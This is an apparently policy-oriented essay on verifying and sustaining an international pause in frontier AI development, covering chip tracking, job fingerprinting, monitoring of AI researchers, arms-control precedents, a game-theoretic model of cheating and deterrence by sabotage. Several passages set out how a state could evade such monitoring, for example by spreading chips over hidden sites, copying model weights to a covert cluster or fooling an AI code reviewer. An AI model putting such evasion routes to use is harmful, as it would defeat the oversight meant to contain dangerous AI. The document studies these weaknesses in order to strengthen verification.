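A data centre just too small for satellites to detect could exceed the proposed limit in little more than a day. Countries could not enforce a limit that low by satellite, so the treaty would depend on sales records, informants and spies.

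A covert project could spread 300,000 chips over 300 ordinary buildings, but training would be slower because the chips would have to exchange data over long distances. The project would also have to keep 300 sites secret. If each site had an independent 1% chance of being discovered in a given year, inspectors would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that year.

The 1.5% figure is fairly pessimistic. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The lower end would be 20,000 of the chips that existed at the end of 2025, which would need about two months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

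### Confirming what a cluster ran

Once inspectors find a cluster, they still need to know what it is doing. One approach is to account for how its time is used, with job logs like those Dean and Larsen propose for companies. Inspectors verify as many jobs as they can, and the owner then has to show that the unexplained time is too short for a forbidden training run.

This leaves little room for error. Suppose inspectors can account for 95% of what 10,000 H100s did in a 30-day month. The other 5% is 360,000 chip-hours, enough at half speed for about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the limit.

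Rerunning a sample of jobs would be a strong test of compliance. The owner of a computing cluster first records a cryptographic fingerprint of all the data that enters and leaves it. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anybody alters the data but does not reveal the data. Inspectors later choose some jobs at random, and the owner must rerun them and get results that match the fingerprints. If inspectors check one job in a hundred, an owner who has run 300 forbidden jobs will fail about 95% of the time.

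Choosing whose computer reruns the work is difficult. The owner may fear that a machine supplied by the inspectors will leak secrets, and the inspectors may suspect that the owner's machine produces false results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic without any processor that both sides have to trust. The records are raw evidence, so inspectors would still have to check that the work was correctly declared and that the rules allowed it.

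Inspectors might instead make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. An answer to a user is only a few kilobytes, but an update to a model with a trillion parameters can be a terabyte. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one such update takes 28 hours. A cheater would need a training method that exchanges much less data, and researchers are making progress on such methods.

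Another idea is to recognise training from the electricity that chips draw. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements on an Nvidia H200, including cases where training was hidden among jobs declared as serving users. Scher and Thiergart expect such classification to be difficult when a state tries to defeat it.

### How long the tools would take

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
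|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Usable now | Inspectors need to enter the data centre |
| Location from response times | About a year | Someone may steal the secret key that identifies a chip |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Small changes to existing equipment | Training methods that exchange little data |
| A tamper-resistant processor beside each chip | Under two years for one version, then installation | A state may find a way to tamper with it |
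| Rerunning samples on a computer both sides trust | Years of research | Nobody has built such a computer |

Most of these estimates come from Scher and Thiergart, who wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they had reviewed would need years of development. An estimate of two years applies only if someone has started the work, and in June 2026 *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) still listed checks on chip use among the methods that need significant research.

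Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology, so governments could begin an agreement before the technology is ready, with inspectors living beside the data centres, and make the checks less intrusive later. The American think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures jointly. This would not commit either country to a slowdown, but if both later wanted one, they could start it sooner.

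### Checking research

Research is harder to inspect because a useful idea may need only a few people and a few chips. Barnett found that about half of a set of important innovations would have been possible with eight H100s, so much of the work could take place in clusters nobody knows how to find.

Scher catalogues 28 measures that could help. Eight are aimed at covert projects, twelve at organisations that declare themselves, five at the use of known chips, and three at keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. They differ greatly in how much they intrude:

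| Measure | What it intrudes on | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Very little | A small or very loyal team |
| Interviews with researchers | Personal privacy | People can lie, and lie detectors are unreliable |
| AI review of a company's code | Trade secrets | Code kept elsewhere, or a reviewer that the company can fool |
| Monitoring software on work computers | Employees' privacy | Work done on other devices |
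| Classifying what AI systems read and write | Users' privacy | Disguised requests and unmonitored chips |
| International search warrants | National sovereignty | Inspectors need to know where to look |

Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective ways to find covert projects. A treaty could reward whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer them and their families asylum.

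Another promising measure is to check large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A covert team could make a discovery on a few hidden chips but would probably want a big cluster to exploit it. If inspectors watch all the big clusters and allow only known methods, the team would have to reveal its discovery or do without a big cluster. This measure fails if the team has enough hidden chips for the final run as well.

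The law would also deter many people even without inspections. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because investors would leave and most researchers would not risk prison. He calls the figure speculative, and it is least convincing for the most dangerous kind of violator, a government that orders the research itself.

### When the researchers run on chips

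Unlike a human researcher, who can have an idea without leaving any record, an AI researcher needs a chip for every step of its thinking. On a monitored cluster, another AI could scan everything the AI researcher writes for signs of forbidden research. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way.

A covert project that uses AI needs far fewer people, so there are fewer who might report it. Suppose each member has an independent 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year. With 500 members, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. With 20 it is 18%, and with five it is 5%.

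A country could also need to hide only a few chips. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, 800 hours of work by Claude agents used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. If an H100 costs about $2.50 an hour to rent, 1,000 of them could support about 110 such agents. Running around the clock, the agents would work as many hours as more than 450 full-time employees. The chips would fit in a building that looks ordinary from above.

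When AI does the research, inspectors can check it more easily on chips they know about but have more trouble detecting it on chips they don't. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem for an agreement, especially if AI can already do the research when the agreement starts. A country could prepare by copying a capable model's weights to a hidden cluster, which would let it continue the research without recruiting experts.

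Inspectors would also have to look beyond training. Slow connections between groups of chips prevent a large training run, but each group can still run AI systems that do research. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* similarly argues that verifying a model's total training compute or the share of chips used for training isn't enough. Inspectors would need to know something about the content of the work, which is what companies and governments most want to keep private.

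### The record of arms control

Nuclear inspections have worked best on what countries declared. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons report their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a complex they were inspecting. The agency responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more access to places a country has not declared.

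The United States and the Soviet Union had more success checking each other's missiles. Under a 1987 treaty they destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. But missiles are large and have no civilian use. Inspectors can count chips too, but the same cluster can serve chatbot users in the morning and train a forbidden model at night.

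The Chemical Weapons Convention covers a whole industry with civilian uses. Its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, by 2023. Syria joined in 2013, but investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member cannot refuse. Scher notes that no country has used this power. It may do little if governments are afraid of accusing another country and then finding nothing.

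The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

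This history weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers. If each Soviet employee had had an independent 1% chance of telling the West each year, the secret could not have lasted a month. A police state can choose loyal staff, keep most of them ignorant of the work's purpose and threaten their families.

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, but some Soviet officials later said they had assumed it was continuing in secret. Without inspections, a country that has stopped a weapons programme may be unable to convince its rival that it has.

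Large training runs would be easier for countries to check than research on algorithms because, like missiles, they require conspicuous equipment, which comes from a few suppliers. Algorithm research is closer to biological weapons research, since small laboratories can do it and much of the same work has legitimate purposes.

### When inspection is itself a threat

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the country being monitored. When no level of monitoring does both, rivals keep arming even if both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

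Countries have reason to fear that inspections could be used for spying. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. AI inspectors would learn where a country's data centres are, how they get their power and perhaps how to break into them. A rival could use this information to steal a model's weights or plan an attack. If the armed forces used the same clusters, inspectors might also learn about military plans.

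Governments have rejected inspections before. In 2001 the United States turned down a draft plan to add them to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspectors would endanger defence and commercial secrets and still fail to catch cheaters.

Better tools could let countries prove compliance without revealing secrets. Nuclear scientists have developed devices that measure a warhead behind a barrier and show inspectors only a pass or a fail. Similarly, an AI could review a company's code and report only violations, and cryptographic fingerprints could confirm a computing job without making its contents public. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that near-term research on such methods would reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns, making agreements more likely. But both sides have to trust the tools. A government that suspects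 a device has a hidden flaw won't believe its results or assurances that it leaks nothing.

Negotiators can also choose rules that can be checked without countries revealing as much. The first nuclear arms agreements between the superpowers set limits that each side could check by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In AI, counting chips or confirming that a data centre has no power reveals much less than judging whether a new training method is safe.

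Finally, a government will accept more exposure if it is more afraid of what could happen without an agreement. A government that sees AI as an ordinary military advantage may refuse inspectors it would admit if it thought an AI race had a 10% chance of killing everyone. With that belief, it would still face the trade-off, but it would find more agreements worth the exposure.

### The cost in surveillance

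Surveillance would cover many people who have done nothing wrong. Scher warns that governments could misuse these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that clumsy rules could damage unrelated work. Reading what AI systems write could mean scanning the conversations of more than a billion people. AI companies already scan for prohibited uses, but a treaty would give foreign inspectors a say in how they do it.

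If few researchers break the rules, even a good test would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose inspectors screen 30,000 researchers, 30 of whom are violators, with a test that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 27 violators and about 1,500 innocent people. It might be tolerable to use such a test to decide whom to question further, but punishing people because it flagged them would be indefensible.

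Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help authoritarian governments. But like other defenders of restraint, they think a race would concentrate power even more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. They point out that democracies already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research. They would define inspectors' powers narrowly to limit abuse.

This is a fair defence of inspecting data centres, which affects a small number of large companies. It is weaker as a defence of monitoring researchers, who may number in the tens of thousands, and a government could silence a critic by calling the critic's work forbidden research. The defence would fail for home computers, which might become powerful enough to matter if methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and say that trying would be morally undesirable.

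## How long can an agreement last?

Good inspections could get an agreement started, but they may not keep it going. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models a pause between two rival countries and finds that it can become unsustainable even if neither cheats. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project would need less and less time to succeed.

### How a follower catches up

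The model covers the period between two milestones: AI that automates machine-learning engineering, and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leading country's capability, *F*, rises from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second, at a speed of

φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

Here *K* is the country's compute, *x* is the share it spends on capability research, and φ(*F*) is how productive research is with AI of capability *F*. Because of the square root, quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed of progress. Productivity rises tenfold between the milestones, because better AI does better research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the whole period takes 18 months at full speed. The second half of the progress takes only about three of those months.

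The other country, the follower, has a lower capability, *f*, and advances at a speed of

own research + δ(*F* − *f*)

The second term, diffusion, is what the follower learns from the leader's methods. It closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

A leader that halts therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed *a* and the gap is *G*, it catches up after

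ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ months

Suppose that each month the follower's own research closes 3.4% of the original gap and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap. The follower would catch up in six months if it kept its starting speed, but diffusion adds less as the gap shrinks, so 31% of the gap is left after six months and closing it takes another six. Gan's main example has the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, both from the AI Futures Project. In that example, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

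If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same while their compute keeps growing. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause can do its own research twice as fast as it could on the first day, and one that starts after two years can do it four times as fast. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

### What monitoring has to achieve

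Gan treats the catch-up time as the leader's response window, less any time the leader needs to restart its own programme. To work out whether the two countries would keep the agreement, he values survival at 1 and full control of the future at 4, then subtracts the cost of developing AI or of waiting:

| Outcome for one country | Risk of catastrophe | Share of control | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
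| Both pause | 10% | Half | 0.2 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It advances in secret and succeeds | 20% | All | 0.8 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | Half | 0.8 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Its rival advances in secret and succeeds | 20% | None | 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, if a country cheats and its rival finds out in time, the rival restarts and the cheater gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. Complying yields 2.5, so cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of escaping detection is at most (2.5 − 1.0) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 68%.

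Let *m* be the rate at which monitoring would expose a secret advance, which is roughly the chance of exposure in any one month. The chance of escaping detection for a whole window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). Deterrence therefore requires

*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*

where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 by which cooperation beats racing. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 27 × 0.383 / 1.5, or 6.89 months.

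| Months into the pause | Response window | Detection rate needed | Cost of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 3.2% a month | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 4.4% a month | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 5.4% a month | 1.46 |
| 18.9 | 6.89 months | 5.6% a month | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 6.7% a month | 1.80 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. Two years into the pause, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would give up 1.80 to gain 1.50.

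Even while an agreement lasts, it provides only modest security. Monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating would still miss 68% of any secret advances attempted anyway. Reducing that to 10% would require six times as much monitoring from the first day, about three and a half times the most that either country would pay for. If each country expects the other to race, both may race even when monitoring is affordable.

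### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress | 2.5 |
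| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

In the example, matched safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. That makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting, so the agreement needs a window of 5.44 months. Doubling the cost of monitoring raises the window needed to 13.79 months, more than the 12 available on the first day. Halving the cost keeps the agreement going until month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up.

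The last two rows matter because the follower in the main example is weak. Its own research runs as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute, and it gets the rest of its speed by learning from the leader. A follower that is also six months behind but has equal compute catches up in 4.4 months. In that case, the two countries could not start an agreement at the example's prices, but they could if monitoring cost half as much.

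### How much of this Gan assumes

Nobody has measured the values in the game, and Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of values for survival and control. The monitoring cost is also invented. The physical side of the model relies on judgements by the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader develops AI at full speed.

The date depends heavily on these choices. The game assumes milder risks than the rest of the model, where a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. If the game used that figure, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than rejoin the race. Its threat to restart would therefore not be credible, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be survivable enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement would then last only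 until month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the countries have so little to gain from cooperating that the agreement ends by month 0.1.

The model is also pessimistic in assuming that the follower can run its entire programme in secret. If inspectors can watch the large data centres, a follower that cheats can use only its hidden chips. If those chips were a hundredth of its compute, its own research would run at a tenth of the speed, and the constant-speed formula would give a catch-up time of about 28 months instead of 12.

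Gan also counts it as a win when a follower passes the leader's paused systems. But in his simulation, a leader that restarts after the full 36-month pause still reaches the second milestone first. If only reaching that milestone first matters, the follower gains no decisive advantage by cheating.

The window shrinks for as long as the cheater's compute grows, however long it was on the first day. This result is more robust than the month 18.9 figure, which is not a forecast.

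### Could Plan A's pause last five years?

Plan A would hold AI at the level of the best human experts for 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation is worthwhile in the main example. It would also raise both countries' capabilities together, so they would be roughly equal when the pause began.

Between equals, a cheater is ahead from the first day, and Gan measures the window as the time it needs to build a decisive lead. If that means as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months, the window *d* months into the pause is

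17.3 × ln(1 + 2^(−*d*/12)) months

This gives 12 months at the start and 3.9 months after two years. Extended to the end of Plan A's pause, the same calculation gives 16 days. Monitoring would have to be about 13 times cheaper than in the main example for both countries to keep paying for it. Plan A also pauses at a higher capability level than the example does, and more capable AI would probably make a breakout even faster.

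Under Plan A, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, so they could stop the window in Gan's model from shrinking by adding no more compute. But the plan's booming economy would need many chips, and the governments would have to rely on inspectors to keep those chips from being used for forbidden research.

### When only one country holds back

In Gan's model, a country's own safety rules can make the world more dangerous if there is no agreement. One rule, much like Amodei's waiting period, makes the leader do its research with an older AI model while the follower keeps racing. When the follower is left out of the calculation, the leader's risk of causing a catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. But the total risk from both countries rises from 80% to 87%. A ceiling on the leader's monthly risk raises the total to 97%.

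Both rules slow the leader most at the end, when its systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to build equally dangerous systems. Spreading the delay out works better. If the leader spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout, the total risk falls to 41%. A 12-month pause at the start, spent on safety research, lowers it to 29%.

All these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because its AI can protect everyone. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, the total is 99% with a race, 97% with the waiting period and 94% with the pause. One-sided limits then do no harm but achieve little. A country that means to restrain itself alone, as under a law like Amodei's, should do more of it early.

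### What would take the option away

A government that sees no need for a pause today may want one later and find that it can no longer impose it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists 15 developments that could have this effect and rates how hard each would be to undo. They fall into four groups:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
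| Hardware | | AI chips, or the factories that make them, spread too widely to track | States learn to fool the monitoring of chips |
| Training limits | Better methods; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer | Training across many small sites; bans on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains, releases or loses control of one | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries, or the United States and China go to war | Company lobbying; states refuse inspections or will not enforce the rules |

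The training of a dangerous model matters most, because it changes what governments have to control. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with the weights can run it on a few. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on many machines. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone, so once such a model exists, inspectors have to watch small clusters as well as large ones.

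Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to build a catastrophic one. The world may already be close to that threshold, given how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. He warns that nobody will recognise a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. Plan A would cross the threshold deliberately, since it pauses only after AI can do expert research.

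His recommendations would not slow AI. Governments would locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. They would also use export controls to keep chip-making in a few places, and fund monitoring tools that can withstand a hostile state. Companies would have to report their models' capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, possibly to resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. The United States and China could start by telling each other where their main data centres are.

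A government could adopt nearly all of these measures even if it doubts that it will ever want a pause. They should also make monitoring cheaper, and in Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring makes an agreement last almost 13 months longer.

### Sanctions

Monitoring deters violations only if detection leads to a response. In Gan's account, the response is to restart the race. That is a poor threat if the race might kill everyone, so an agreement may need a punishment that hurts the violator without endangering the punisher.

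Economic sanctions are the mildest option. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit in advance to sanctions and diplomatic penalties against states that steal its models or attack its AI infrastructure. Officials would have a detailed, mostly classified plan, and the public version would be deliberately less specific. The proposal is meant to protect American AI rather than enforce a pause, but treaty members could prepare penalties for violators in the same way. Preparation matters because slow responses shorten the agreement. In Gan's example, a two-month delay in responding shortens it by eight months.

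Sanctions would probably work best on smaller countries that depend on imported chips. A great power that has already hidden its chips can absorb a few months of lost trade if it expects to dominate the world afterwards.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes a much harsher threat. It argues that states will sabotage any rival project that threatens to give one country control of superintelligence. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It needs no treaty to begin, because each country holds back for fear of sabotage.

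A threatened state would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to agree on what each step means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a war. They also want states to develop better cyberattacks to reduce the need for bombing. They would deliberately keep AI projects vulnerable, much as the superpowers kept themselves vulnerable by limiting missile defences in 1972.

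Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reduce the scheme to a condition very like Gan's: each country must detect and stop a dangerous project before it can break out. Critics doubt that countries could do this.

Detection is the weakest point. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies can count chips and data centres, but that these are a poor guide to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. A country might also overestimate a rival's progress and bomb it for stockpiling chips meant for an ordinary cloud service. If analysts reviewed a rival every three months with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years would be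 64%. The spying needed to avoid such mistakes can look like an attempt to steal the technology.

The threat might also start the war it is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the United States suggested in 2018 that it might respond to a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might decide that American domination was a smaller risk than war, and if American leaders expected this, they would ignore the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), add that the scheme works only if the people who matter already believe in it, though they accept that a race also raises the risk of escalation.

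Finally, the target can defend itself. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the work elsewhere or put it underground. It could also hide its progress and threaten massive retaliation. Barnett and Scher worry that repeated sabotage would stop working, because the victim would learn from each attack what to repair.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Rivals will spy, panic and consider attacking whether or not anyone names the situation, so it is better to agree on rules. They compare sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which work by disrupting the project and need no retaliation. RAND researchers had objected that a threat to destroy a programme cannot persuade a country to give it up, because the country loses the programme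 either way. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined rival would still have to spend heavily on defences, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

That is a good defence of sabotage as a last resort against a country that is racing anyway, but a less convincing reason to rely on sabotage where a verified agreement is possible. Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede this, since they hope deterrence will lead to inspections. Their main red line, fully autonomous AI research, is also hard to see from outside. Companies are automating research gradually, and an attacker would have to decide whether people were still making enough of the decisions. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that stage to last months or years before it produces superintelligence. If it took weeks, a rival might not have time to confirm that the line had been crossed.

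Some researchers at the think tank RAND would instead make a rival's lead less threatening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to deter AI-driven conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. Gan's model suggests why reducing the threat from a lead could help an agreement last. Between equal rivals, cooperation is worthwhile until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is enough to win, and until month 22.8 if winning takes an 18-month lead.

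### Conditions for lasting restraint

An agreement that is to last for years would have to meet most of these conditions:

1. **Both governments fear the race.** In Gan's game, cooperation ends almost at once when the risk at full speed is 25%, because neither country gains enough to pay for monitoring.
2. **They can detect cheating and respond within the window.** The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme for years, so a treaty has to concentrate on things that inspectors can find, such as large clusters.
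3. **They would really carry out the response.** A threat to restart a race that is 80% likely to end in catastrophe deters nobody, and no country has ever used its right to demand a short-notice inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.
4. **The compute available to a cheater stops growing, or monitoring improves as fast as it grows.** Two years of growth cut the window in Gan's example from 12 months to 5.74.
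5. **Better methods do not take the place of chips.** At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a project with a tenth of a halted leader's compute draws level in 15 months.
6. **AI that can do AI research stays on chips that inspectors watch.** Nobody can verify that a country has deleted a model, and at the prices in Anthropic's experiment, 1,000 hidden chips could run about 110 research agents.
7. **Safety research continues on both sides.** Matching it adds more than six months to Gan's agreement, and without it the countries would end the pause facing much the same danger as before.
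8. **The parties agree in advance how the restraint will end.** A restart that comes before a cheater could catch up removes much of the reason to cheat, but it is only safe if the research has met the conditions for resuming by then.
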